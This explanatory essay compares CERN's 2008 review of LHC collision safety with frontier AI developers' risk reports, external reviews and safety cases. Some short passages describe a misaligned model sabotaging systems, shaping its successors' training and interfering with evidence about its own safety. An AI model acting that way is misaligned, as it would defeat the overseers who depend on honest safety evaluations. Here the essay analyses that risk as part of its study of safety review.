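# CERN's review of LHC safety compared with AI developers certifying their own models

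## What are CERN and the AI developers each certifying?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) is a particle accelerator at CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, near Geneva. Before it first circulated beams, on 10 September 2008, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth. Physicists at CERN wrote a report concluding that the machine presented no danger. A committee of scientists that advises CERN's governing Council endorsed the report, and CERN published it for anyone to criticise. The companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models now write their own assessments of whether their models could contribute to a catastrophe, and publish them with some passages removed. Both are examples of self-certification, in which the organisation that built a technology and wants to use it also judges whether it is safe.

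Scientists have rarely had to make such a judgment about their own work. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* lists only five examples. The earliest is the Manhattan Project, whose physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. AI is another of the five, but according to AI Impacts, its researchers, unlike the physicists, had no agreed method for calculating the risk as of late 2023.

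### The collider and the feared accidents

The LHC is a ring 27 kilometres long, 100 metres underground. Superconducting magnets guide two beams of particles around it in opposite directions at close to the speed of light, and the beams meet at four points where detectors record the debris (CERN, *Large Hadron Collider*). The particles are usually protons and sometimes lead nuclei. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) gives the design energy as 7 TeV (trillion electronvolts) per proton, a little over 7,000 times the energy contained in a proton's mass. This is tiny by everyday standards, and the review compares a collision to one between two mosquitoes. But the energy is concentrated in a space smaller than an atom, where it can turn into new particles.

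Ellis and his four co-authors made up the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG), and theirs is the report that CERN relied on in 2008. They considered four hypothetical objects:

- A microscopic black hole would be a minute object with gravity so strong that nothing falling into it could get out again. General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, does not allow the LHC to make one, though some speculative theories with extra dimensions of space do. The feared accident is a black hole that settles inside the Earth and keeps absorbing matter.
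- A strangelet would be a small lump of matter containing roughly equal numbers of three kinds of quark (up, down and strange), where ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. Most theorists expect strangelets to fall apart within about a nanosecond. The fear concerns a stable one that converts the ordinary matter it touches into more strange matter.
- A vacuum bubble would be a region where empty space has dropped into a lower-energy state than the present one. It would expand, and could destroy the whole universe along with the Earth.
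- A magnetic monopole would be a particle with a single magnetic pole, north or south. In some theories monopoles make protons decay, so one that was light enough for the LHC to produce might eat its way through matter.

In the 1970s Stephen Hawking argued that black holes must lose energy, because quantum mechanics requires pairs of particles and antiparticles to form near their edges. When one member of a pair falls in, the other can escape and carry energy away, an effect called Hawking radiation. A microscopic black hole would lose all its energy this way almost at once. Ellis and colleagues reported a broad consensus among physicists that the effect is real, but they did not rest the safety case on it alone because no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect it directly.

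The other is cosmic rays, particles from outer space that constantly strike the Earth and every other astronomical body. Some carry far more energy than any accelerator can supply. A cosmic-ray proton that hits a stationary target needs about 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts to match an LHC collision, and astronomers have observed rays of around 10<sup>20</sup>. Ellis and colleagues estimated that enough of them have hit the Earth since it formed to equal about a hundred thousand complete LHC programmes, and the Earth has survived. The comparison's one weak point is that whatever a cosmic ray creates flies onward at high speed, whereas two beams meeting head-on can create something slow enough to stay in the Earth. This difference doesn't matter for vacuum bubbles, but it matters a great deal for a stable black hole with no electric charge, because one made by a cosmic ray would pass straight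 through the planet. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano wrote a separate technical paper on that possibility.

### Frontier models and the harms that developers assess

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, for example Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, answer questions about chemistry and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Because "frontier" is relative, a model can lose that status when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed.

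A catastrophe is harder to define for AI than it was for the LHC. California defines it in the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, according to National Law Review's *California Governor Newsom Signs Groundbreaking AI Legislation into Law* (2025). *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, summarises the definition as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage to property, in a single incident. The incident might involve a model that helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, conducts a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's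 voluntary framework for such risks, uses "catastrophic" only for much larger harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the destabilisation of global systems, so an incident with sixty deaths could meet California's definition and fall far short of Anthropic's.

Anthropic assessed three dangers in its August 2026 risk report. The most familiar is help with weapons. The company asks whether a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. A separate, higher threshold is whether the model could stand in for the few world-leading specialists otherwise needed to develop a new weapon.

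The second danger is loss of control, which Anthropic calls misalignment in high-stakes settings. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. If it had wide access to sensitive systems, it could commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe irreversibly more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to appear first inside AI companies, where a model might influence how its successors are trained and the evidence about its own safety. CERN does not face this problem, because a collider cannot interfere with its own safety review.

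Another danger is AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and much of the increase is plausibly due to automation. The harm is indirect, since progress that fast could bring the other dangers before anyone had prepared for them.

### System cards, risk reports and safety cases

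A developer publishes a system card when it releases a model. The card describes what that one model can do, how it behaved in tests and what safeguards surround it. A risk report has a broader scope and is not timed to model releases. Anthropic's first risk report under its current policy (February 2026) evaluates how far the company's AI systems pose catastrophic risks, given their capabilities and the measures against misuse and failure. Anthropic includes every model it has released, and any model in internal use that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered.

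A safety case is a step-by-step argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A developer can include one in another document. The misalignment chapter in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this form. Its eight numbered claims, some with sub-claims, begin with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report treats the other two dangers more loosely, as the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points out. Anthropic also expressed its conclusion as a degree of risk, rating the risk from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in its previous report, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Ellis and colleagues, by contrast, had written that there was no basis for any conceivable threat from the LHC.

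### Four kinds of check

How far an outsider can rely on any of these documents depends partly on who checked it and who chose the checker. Four arrangements for checking recur in both fields.

In a builder's own check, an organisation's staff examine its product. The LSAG report is an example, since most of its authors worked in CERN's theory division. The legal scholar Eric Johnson observes in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) that CERN never presented the group as independent. A developer's risk report is also a builder's own check, because staff draft it and the chief executive approves it.

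In a builder-appointed review, the organisation invites outsiders to assess its work. The LHC Safety Study Group, a mostly outside panel appointed by CERN's management, completed CERN's first LHC safety report in 2003. A recent AI example is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It assessed the August report at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, which readers know only because METR disclosed the terms. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers state that none of their conclusions changed before publication.

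In an outside-appointed review, someone other than the builder chooses the reviewer, as when a government assigns its own staff to test a model before release. CERN's second opinion on the LSAG report fits this description less clearly. The president of the CERN Council, the body of member states that governs the laboratory, requested it from the Scientific Policy Committee (SPC), about 20 scientists who advise the Council. The *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* calls the result an independent opinion. It was independent of the management that had commissioned the LSAG report, but the Council and the committee are both part of CERN, so the review falls somewhere between builder-appointed and outside-appointed. Anthropic has a rather similar arrangement. According to its log of changes to the policy, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which shares in the company's governance, has had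 the power to request an external review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers.

Anyone who can follow the published evidence can scrutinize it without being appointed as a reviewer. Critics of the LHC wrote papers proposing ways it might still be dangerous, and physicists published replies. Outsiders also scrutinize AI developers' risk reports. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read all 186 pages of the August edition of Anthropic's report and wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that he was moderately reassured, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst.

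A reviewer can be independent without having full access to the evidence. The SPC's panel worked from the LSAG report and the Giddings–Mangano paper, which were both public, so a physicist who wasn't on the panel could read exactly what it had read. When an AI developer redacts its risk report, the readers over whom it has the least influence see the least evidence.

### One machine and a series of models

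CERN's conclusion applied to one machine working within a fixed range of energies. The SPC called the black-hole argument entirely valid for the LHC, but said it would need further work before anyone applied it to future colliders of much higher energy. The conclusion still held for the LHC when CERN switched it off for an upgrade on 29 June 2026, nearly eighteen years after the first beams. According to CERN's shutdown announcement, the machine will return in 2030 with a luminosity (in effect, a rate of collisions) up to ten times that of the original design. Even with ten times as many LHC collisions, cosmic rays would already have produced about ten thousand times more on Earth.

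A developer certifies a changing set of models rather than a single object of this kind. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 requires a short transparency report for every new or substantially modified frontier model. Anthropic also issues a full risk report every three to six months, with a separate analysis in between if it releases a significantly more capable model. Each report describes the company's models as they stood on a particular date. The August 2026 report covered "Model 2", an internal model that appeared to be more powerful than the best one on sale and that Anthropic had no plan to release. The rules also change quickly. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* went through five versions between February and July 2026.

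Protons colliding at 7 TeV per beam behave the same way whoever runs the accelerator, but an AI model is used in many ways. Customers use it for tasks the developer never tested, the developer's own engineers use it to build the next model, and some people try to break its safeguards. Anthropic expects its protections against weapons misuse to keep meeting its own standard, but declines to guarantee this because attackers continually adapt.

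## How did CERN review the LHC's safety before start-up?

CERN reviewed the dangers of LHC collisions twice before the machine started, in a short report of 2003 and in a longer round of work in 2007 and 2008. Both came after a review at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, New York, which in 1999 was commissioning the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine that smashes gold nuclei together. The three reviews produced five documents:

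| Document | Who asked for it | Who wrote it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| RHIC report | Brookhaven's director | Four physicists | October 1999 |
| 2003 Study Group report | CERN's management | Six physicists | 2003 |
| Giddings–Mangano paper | Nobody; the authors began it themselves | Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano | June 2008 |
| LSAG report | CERN's management | Five physicists | 20 June 2008 |
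| SPC opinion | The President of the CERN Council | A panel of five SPC members | 20 June 2008 |

### The RHIC review

Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California had earlier faced a similar worry about the Bevalac, an accelerator it created in 1974 to study dense nuclear matter. An internal committee considered whether the machine might form a kind of matter that could destroy the Earth. According to *Disaster Scenarios at Nuclear Accelerators*, the abstract of a conference talk, the committee judged the possibility remote and concluded that the experiments should go ahead.

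In the July 1999 issue of Scientific American, a reader named Walter Wagner asked whether RHIC, the collider at Brookhaven, might make a small black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but added that the collisions might produce strangelets, which he thought would be harmless. According to a later account in Scientific American, the exchange set off many newspaper stories. On 18 July the Sunday Times of London reported that the machine could destroy the Earth, and according to Physics World, Brookhaven received letters and calls from as far away as India and Australia.

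John Marburger, the laboratory's director, replied the next day in a statement that Held forwarded to a physics mailing list (*Dangerous Ion Colliding Experiment?*, 1999). Marburger wrote that responsible scientists had already concluded there was no chance of a disaster, and that he had asked experts to collect the arguments in a single report. A member of the public wrote to ask why the laboratory needed the report if there was no chance of a disaster. Marburger told the newspaper Newsday that he had decided on it several weeks earlier, to explain why the wilder speculation was not credible. He had therefore announced the conclusion before the panel reported, and he had also promised to publish whatever the panel wrote.

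Physics Today's *Experts Dismiss Doomsday Scenarios for RHIC* lists the panel's members as Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. They finished by the end of September, according to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), and on 6 October Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) announced that the report was on the laboratory's website. The four concluded in the *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* that well-established physics excluded every catastrophe they had considered, and they saw "no reason to delay the commissioning of RHIC". The collider began its experiments in the summer of 2000.

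### CERN's first report

Luciano Maiani, then CERN's Director-General, appointed a committee of his own soon afterwards, which became the LHC Safety Study Group. The physicist Calogero described the appointment as recent in *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?* (2001). Ellis and colleagues later wrote that CERN's management had asked a panel of independent experts to report on the LHC's safety because earlier accelerators had raised safety questions and the LHC was likely to raise them too. Brookhaven's panel had started work at about the time RHIC circulated its first beam, which Calogero thought "a bit late in the game", whereas CERN appointed its committee years before the LHC was ready.

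The group's 14-page report, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003), found no basis for any conceivable threat. Five of the six authors worked at institutions other than CERN. CERN published the report in its own monograph series, and the Council received a presentation of it in 2003. In its later accounts, CERN does not mention a second group checking this report, although the SPC checked the next one.

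Calogero thought the experts who had written about RHIC were competent and honest, but sometimes too aware of how their findings would look to the public. He proposed a more adversarial process in which a blue team would try to assess the danger objectively, a red team would genuinely try to prove the experiment dangerous, and the two would then debate. CERN's management instead asked for one report in the early 2000s and an update of it in 2007.

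### The LSAG and the Giddings–Mangano paper

By 2007 the LHC was nearing completion, and journalists and members of the public were asking whether it was safe. Johnson writes in *The Black Hole Case* that these enquiries led CERN's management to set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG). In *The LHC is safe*, a talk to colleagues at CERN, Ellis (2008) also dated the management's request for a safety review to 2007.

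The mandate was to review the arguments in the 2003 report and earlier studies, and to update them using results from RHIC and recent theoretical ideas about new phenomena. The five members, Ellis and colleagues, set out to consider every scenario in the scientific literature that raised a possible safety issue. This scope would have excluded any danger that nobody had yet published, but they argued that their method of comparing the LHC with natural collisions could extend to new suggestions, and the SPC later agreed.

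The most important new work began outside the mandate. Giddings, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, had co-written a paper on colliders as possible black-hole factories. It prompted so many questions about safety that he decided to study the matter properly. Mangano, one of the five LSAG members, volunteered to join him, and they started in the second half of 2007. They asked what would happen if microscopic black holes did not evaporate, although almost all physicists expect them to. The result was *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), a long technical paper.

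Johnson reports that Giddings and Mangano gave the finished paper to the LSAG before releasing it to the public or other scientists. The LSAG then wrote its own report, which relies on the paper to argue that stable black holes would pose no danger. Mangano was an author of both documents, and outsiders could not yet examine either.

### The Scientific Policy Committee's opinion

To answer the Council President's request, the SPC formed a panel of five of its members: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, Gerard 't Hooft (a Nobel laureate in physics), Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner.

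A panel of CERN's Scientific Policy Committee reviewed the LSAG report and the Giddings–Mangano paper, and presented its conclusions to the full committee at its meeting on 16–17 June 2008. All 20 members approved the conclusions, according to CERN (2008). The committee did not record when the two documents arrived or how long the panel spent on them.

The panel's four-page opinion follows the order of the LSAG report and endorses its conclusion on each hypothetical danger. The panel also distinguished between stronger and weaker arguments. On stable black holes, it accepted the argument from white dwarfs (small, dense remnants of stars) as sufficient for the LHC. It noted that a second argument, from neutron stars, relied on properties of cosmic rays and neutrinos that scientists still had to confirm. Noticing this probably required a close reading of the technical paper. However, the opinion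 contains no new calculations and no list of questions to the authors, so a reader cannot tell whether the panel reworked any of the results or only followed the reasoning.

The documents became public within days. The SPC's chairman, Professor Fernandez, reported to the Council in a restricted session on 19 June, and the Council agreed to present the opinion at its open session the next day. On 20 June CERN released the LSAG report and a non-technical summary in ten languages. By then the SPC had endorsed the report, so critics could not put their objections to the panel while it was still deliberating. They had just under twelve weeks before the first beam, though they expected fewer at the time because CERN planned to start in August.

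### Journals and endorsements

Physical Review D published the Giddings–Mangano paper on 18 August. Anonymous referees from astrophysics and particle physics had reviewed it, according to CERN's archived web page *The safety of the LHC*. The American Physical Society, which publishes the journal, highlighted the paper and commissioned a commentary from Professor Peskin of the Stanford Linear Accelerator Center, who endorsed the paper's conclusions. Journal of Physics G published the LSAG report on 5 September, five days before the first beam. CERN (2008) announced the publication the same day, reiterating in the headline that the LHC was safe.

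Peer review added something to the earlier checks because journal editors, not CERN, choose the referees. This mattered most for the Giddings–Mangano paper, which contained the new calculations. It added much less for the LSAG report, because the report's black-hole argument came from a paper that another journal's referees had already accepted, and the SPC had endorsed the whole report in June. A reader who spotted a serious error on the day of publication would have had five days to convince the authors and CERN's management before start-up. The management had not made start-up depend on a journal's verdict, and had announced on 20 June that all the necessary evaluations were complete.

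The collisions that critics feared came later than expected. CERN circulated beams on 10 September 2008 without making them collide head-on, and a breakdown later that month delayed the first collisions until November 2009.

The LSAG also planned one check for after start-up. Its case against strangelets used a model in which a collision between heavy nuclei behaves like a furnace too hot for strangelets to form. Ellis and colleagues wrote that a thousand heavy-ion collisions at the LHC would be enough for a first test of the model, and that this test would be among the first analyses of the data. CERN later reported that the data had confirmed the key parts of the argument, and published the details in a 2011 addendum to the LSAG report.

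Three professional bodies endorsed the report. The executive committee of the American Physical Society's Division of Particles and Fields issued a statement supporting it. The particle and nuclear physics section of the German Physical Society also endorsed the conclusions and put a German translation of the full text on its website. The UK Institute of Physics endorsed the report in the press release announcing its publication in Journal of Physics G, which the Institute publishes. *LHC switch-on fears are completely unfounded* (2008), a notice from the same day, described the report as the most comprehensive evidence available that the LHC posed no threat. CERN says all three bodies reviewed the report but does not describe how. The Institute's endorsement seems the weakest of the three, since publishers normally praise the papers they announce.

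CERN also quoted well-known physicists on its website, including Stephen Hawking and Roger Penrose. There are seven statements, one signed jointly by three people. Only two, by the astronomer Martin Rees and the Russian physicist V.A. Rubakov, mention the LSAG report. The others are evidence that eminent physicists believed the LHC was safe, but not that they had checked the argument CERN was relying on.

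### Who could have stopped the machine?

Robert Aymar, the Director-General in 2008, ran the laboratory day to day and could presumably have postponed the start. The Council had authority over him, while the Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) could only advise. Johnson explains that each member state has one vote on the Council and that a simple majority settles most questions. CERN had 20 member states at the time, so eleven governments together could probably have halted the LHC, but one alone could not.

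French and Swiss regulators had reviewed the safety of the beam dump, the block of carbon that absorbs the beam when operators need to get rid of it. CERN does not mention any review by them of the risks from black holes or strangelets. Its immunity from legal process in both countries also limited what their courts could do.

There is no sign that the Council voted on whether to start the LHC in light of the LSAG report. CERN Council's *Hundred and Forty-Seventh Session of Council* (2008) records that on 19 June the Council "took note" of the SPC's findings, in particular the conclusion that there was no basis for concern. By contrast, it unanimously approved the 2009 draft budget the same day and changes to the staff rules on working hours the next day. The session's agenda has no separate item for the LSAG report, which came up during the SPC chairman's oral report.

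The published decisions are only a summary, so the delegates may have discussed the report at more length than the decisions show. Fuller minutes exist, and the agenda in CERN Council's *Hundred-and-Forty-Eighth Session* (2008) lists a draft of them for approval that September, but they do not appear to be available online.

Aymar's statement in CERN's press release of 20 June came closest to a formal sign-off. "With this report," he said, the laboratory had "fulfilled every safety and environmental evaluation necessary" for safe operation. He also looked forward to "the earliest possible LHC start-up". Torsten Åkesson, the President of the Council, said that Aymar had been right to commission an assessment of even the most unlikely scenarios, and pointed to the SPC's endorsement. Neither man mentioned a decision that had been waiting for the assessment's result. When the Council met, five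 of the LHC's eight sectors were already at or near their operating temperature.

The RHIC panel had addressed start-up more directly, stating that it saw no reason for delay. Ellis and colleagues concluded there was nothing to fear from new particles, and the SPC agreed, but neither group made a recommendation about start-up. CERN's management and Council did not publish a test that the LHC had to pass or say what finding would have led them to postpone it. They probably treated the start-up as settled unless somebody found a danger. If so, the report gave them no reason to stop, but they never required it as a licence to run the machine.

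By September, LHC safety had become a small part of the Council's business. Straumann (2008), in *Report from CERN council*, briefed Swiss particle physicists on the Council's work on 9 September, the day before the first beam. The LSAG and black holes were the last entry on a slide headed "Other items". CERN Council's *Hundred and Forty-Eighth Session of Council* (2008) records that on 18 September the Council took note of an update on LHC safety from the Director-General and congratulated the staff on the successful start. The Council also agreed to scan its past papers so that they could go online, and asked for a proposal on which documents it should not make public immediately after its sessions.

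## Could outsiders check the physics, and what did they find?

Outsiders could repeat most of CERN's argument because it relied on published equations and published measurements of cosmic rays and stars. The simplest part takes a few lines of multiplication, but only a trained physicist could check the hardest part, the treatment of stable black holes in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Giddings and Mangano set out their formulas and assumptions in that paper and listed the stars they relied on. Several physicists examined the safety arguments for RHIC and the LHC and found gaps in some of them, though nobody showed that a disaster was likely.

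### The cosmic-ray count

Two LHC protons collide with a combined energy of 14 TeV. A cosmic ray that hits a proton at rest needs far more energy than that, because most of it goes into carrying the debris forward. The energy it needs is roughly

E ≈ (14 TeV)<sup>2</sup> / 2m<sub>p</sub>

where m<sub>p</sub> is the energy contained in a proton's mass, about 0.00094 TeV. The answer is about 100,000 TeV, or 10<sup>17</sup> electronvolts. Observatories such as Pierre Auger in Argentina measure how many cosmic rays arrive at very high energies. From such measurements, Ellis and colleagues worked out how many LHC-like collisions have already happened on Earth:

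1. About 5 × 10<sup>−14</sup> cosmic rays above this energy hit each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface is about 5 × 10<sup>18</sup> square centimetres, so the whole planet receives about 250,000 a second.
2. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, or 1.4 × 10<sup>17</sup> seconds. Over that time, more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> of these cosmic rays have struck it.
3. At its design rate, the LHC makes about a billion proton collisions a second in each of its two largest detectors, ATLAS and CMS, for about ten million seconds a year. Over the planned life of the experiments this comes to about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions in each detector, or 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> altogether.
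4. Dividing the second total by the third gives about 150,000, hence the estimate of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes.

The composition of the cosmic rays is the least certain input. If they were all heavy nuclei, each would share its energy among many protons and neutrons, and the count would fall by a factor roughly equal to the number of these particles in the nucleus. Iron has 56, which would still leave the equivalent of a few thousand LHC programmes on Earth. The original estimate gives about a billion programmes for the Sun, which has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, and about 10<sup>31</sup> for all the stars in the visible universe.

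### Why the Earth's survival is not enough

The count does not reflect that the products of cosmic-ray collisions move faster than those of LHC collisions. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a 14 TeV black hole, the heaviest the LHC could produce, would travel within about one part in a hundred million of the speed of light if a cosmic ray made it. Most black holes made at the LHC would also leave the Earth, since its escape velocity is only 11 kilometres a second, but a small fraction might be slow enough to stay.

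Electric charge would remove this difference. A charged black hole loses energy as it passes through matter, as any charged particle does. Giddings and Mangano estimated that the Earth would stop a black hole with a single unit of charge and a mass of up to about 7 TeV, and that the Sun would stop one of well over 100 TeV. Both have survived for billions of years, which rules out dangerous charged black holes.

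A neutral black hole interacts with matter only through its gravity. Giddings and Mangano found that it would need to cross about three million kilometres of Earth-like material, more than 200 times the Earth's diameter, before it slowed down substantially. Cosmic rays could therefore have been making such black holes throughout the Earth's history without any of them stopping inside it.

A black hole could be dangerous in this way only if two unlikely things were true. It would have to be stable, which means it could not evaporate through Hawking radiation. It would also have to lose its charge, usually through the Schwinger mechanism, in which a strong electric field creates pairs of particles that neutralise the black hole. This mechanism depends on quantum principles much like those behind Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole would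 lose its charge this way without also emitting Hawking radiation, but they assumed it could and examined the consequences.

### The white-dwarf argument

They assumed that a neutral, stable black hole was trapped inside the Earth, and calculated how fast it could grow. Wherever the physics was uncertain, they chose the assumption that gave the fastest growth. For example, they treated the Earth's interior as a fluid that falls freely into the black hole, although rock would resist.

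The answer depends on how many dimensions spacetime has. Ordinary spacetime has four, three of space and one of time. The theories in which the LHC could make black holes add further dimensions, curled up so small that nobody has noticed them, and gravity is much stronger than usual at distances shorter than their size. A black hole therefore pulls in matter over a wider area if the extra dimensions are large. When there are more of them, each is smaller:

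| Dimensions of spacetime | Approximate size of the extra dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (only if the extra dimension is strongly curved) | Up to a fraction of a millimetre | About 300,000 years |
| 6 | Half a millimetre | Tens of thousands of years |
| 7 | 4 nanometres | About 6 billion years |
| 8 or more | Smaller than an atom | Hundreds of billions of years |

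With seven or more dimensions, the black hole would do no damage before the Sun reached the end of its natural life, but with five or six it would. Giddings and Mangano conceded that the times for five or six dimensions were "too short to provide comfortable constraints".

For these cases they turned to white dwarfs, which pack about the mass of the Sun into a ball roughly the size of the Earth. This time they reversed their assumptions and chose the slowest growth. They found that a black hole would still consume a white dwarf within a few thousand years in six dimensions, and within 80 million years in seven. In five dimensions, it would consume a white dwarf thousands of times faster than it would consume the Earth. Yet astronomers have found white dwarfs more than a billion years old. If the LHC could make dangerous black holes, cosmic rays would have made them in these stars too, and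 the stars would no longer exist.

The argument only works for white dwarfs that meet certain conditions:

- **Magnetic field:** A strong magnetic field makes incoming cosmic rays radiate away their energy before they reach the surface. Giddings and Mangano therefore used stars with fields below a few hundred thousand gauss.
- **Number of collisions:** Enough cosmic rays must hit the star to make black holes in it. Even on the pessimistic assumption that all the cosmic rays are iron nuclei, a suitable star would collect more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years.
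- **Stopping power:** The star must contain enough matter along the black hole's path to stop it. With six dimensions, the heaviest black hole the LHC could make would need about half of what a white dwarf as massive as the Sun provides along its full diameter. With seven dimensions it would need a star at least 1.1 times as massive as the Sun.

Giddings and Mangano listed eight known stars as examples, with their masses, magnetic fields and ages, so an astronomer could check them against the published surveys. Four of the eight are only 100 to 150 million years old, which leaves little margin if growth takes 80 million years. But two stars, WD1236-495 and WD2159-754, have at least 1.1 times the Sun's mass and are about a billion years old or more.

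Giddings and Mangano also expressed the result without choosing a number of dimensions, using the distance at which gravity changes from its familiar strength to the much stronger form. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole grows too slowly to harm the Earth during the Sun's lifetime. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every possible distance.

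*Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on how to assess very unlikely disasters, praises this layered approach. For a black hole to be dangerous, the argument from Hawking radiation would have to be wrong, and so would the expectation that stable black holes keep their charge and the astronomical evidence. The layers aren't fully independent, since a mistake about quantum gravity could weaken more than one of them, but the last depends much less on theory than the first.

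Johnson objects in *The Black Hole Case* that the LSAG and the SPC made the argument sound stronger than it was. Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance", but the LSAG reported "no conceivable danger" and the SPC excluded "any possibility" of danger. Johnson is right about the wording. He is also right that the hundred thousand programmes do not cover neutral black holes, although Ellis and colleagues explained the difference in speed later in their report. He seems mistaken in faulting the SPC for citing the Sun as evidence. He says Giddings and Mangano never did so, but they used the Sun to rule out charged black holes.

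### Strangelets and Kent's objections

The case against strangelets relied on heat. A strangelet, like an atomic nucleus, holds together only if its parts are moving slowly enough, and collisions between heavy nuclei produce matter at more than a trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues estimated the chance of making one there by using ordinary nuclei, which should be easier to make. In their model, each additional proton or neutron makes a nucleus rarer by a factor of

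exp(−m<sub>N</sub>/T)

where m<sub>N</sub> is the energy in the particle's mass (about 938 million electronvolts) and T is the temperature in the same units (about 165 million). This is about 1 in 300. For a nucleus of ten particles, roughly the smallest size at which a strangelet might be stable, they gave a suppression factor of 3 × 10<sup>−25</sup>. (They seem to have multiplied ten such factors together. Going from one particle to ten takes only nine steps, which would give about 5 × 10<sup>−23</sup>, but the difference is too small to matter.) They expected about 10<sup>10</sup> sufficiently violent heavy-ion collisions over the whole LHC programme, and put the chance of making even one such nucleus through this process at about 10<sup>−13</sup>.

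That estimate was new in 2008. The earlier safety case for RHIC had relied partly on astronomy, and the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent had looked for flaws in it. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate, much as Calogero had proposed for a red team. He did not argue that the risk was large, and he left the question of acceptable risk to other papers.

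Kent examined an argument based on the Moon, which has no atmosphere. Cosmic rays have struck its iron-rich surface directly for billions of years without turning it into strange matter, and the RHIC panel had inferred from this that the chance of a disaster at RHIC was below 1 in 100,000. Kent pointed out that the panel's figure came from collisions of iron with iron, whereas RHIC would collide gold nuclei. If only collisions between nuclei about as heavy as gold could make dangerous strangelets, the Moon's survival would provide no useful limit. The panel had also needed to guess how fast the strangelets would move, because fast ones might break up in the lunar soil while slower ones made at RHIC survived.

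Another group of physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, had proposed an argument that did not rely on the Moon. Cosmic rays also collide with each other in space. If they made dangerous strangelets, some would drift into clouds of gas that later formed stars, and stars would explode more often than astronomers observe. Kent replied that a strangelet might last long enough to destroy the Earth, but not the millions of years it might need to end up in a star. It might also break up at lower speeds than the three had assumed, or react harmlessly with the hydrogen in space but dangerously with heavier elements on Earth.

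Kent also noted the danger of a strangelet reaching the Sun, which both groups had dismissed. Most physicists expect any strangelet to have a positive charge, so ordinary nuclei would repel it, but gravity inside the Sun might overcome that repulsion. Kent thought a strangelet was very unlikely to get there by itself, but worried that someone might reuse contaminated detector parts in a spacecraft sent to the Sun.

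Some of these objections had weakened by 2008. RHIC had by then collided copper nuclei, which are close to iron in size, and Ellis and colleagues reported that the same heat model described the particles from both copper and gold collisions. The particles' speeds were also similar to those the RHIC panel had assumed for strangelets, or more widely spread. This evidence is indirect because nobody has seen a strangelet, but it makes a special danger in gold collisions less plausible. Kent's point about short-lived strangelets held up better. Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that the argument from exploding stars assumes that strangelets do not decay much faster than stars form. They also cited Kent's scenario about the Sun, but replied that it needed an extra unlikely step.

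### Plaga's objections to the black-hole argument

In August 2008, seven weeks after the Giddings–Mangano paper came out, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga posted a critique of it online, *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes*. He called the paper excellent and did not dispute its technical results, but he questioned its assumptions and concluded that a residual risk remained.

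Plaga's main objection concerned black holes that radiate weakly. Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that evaporate almost at once and ones that never evaporate. Plaga used a 2002 model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which a small black hole radiates very little at first and more as it gains mass. In his example, the black hole grows to about a kilogram within a few milliseconds. The pressure of its own radiation then holds back the surrounding matter, so it stops growing and radiates away whatever still falls in. Its power would be about 1,300 times the heat flowing out of the Earth's interior. Near the surface, the effect would be like a 12-megaton explosion every second.

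Plaga calculated that the same object would hardly affect a white dwarf, adding only about a ten-thousandth of the energy the star already loses by cooling. The star would survive, so the existence of old white dwarfs would not rule out such black holes.

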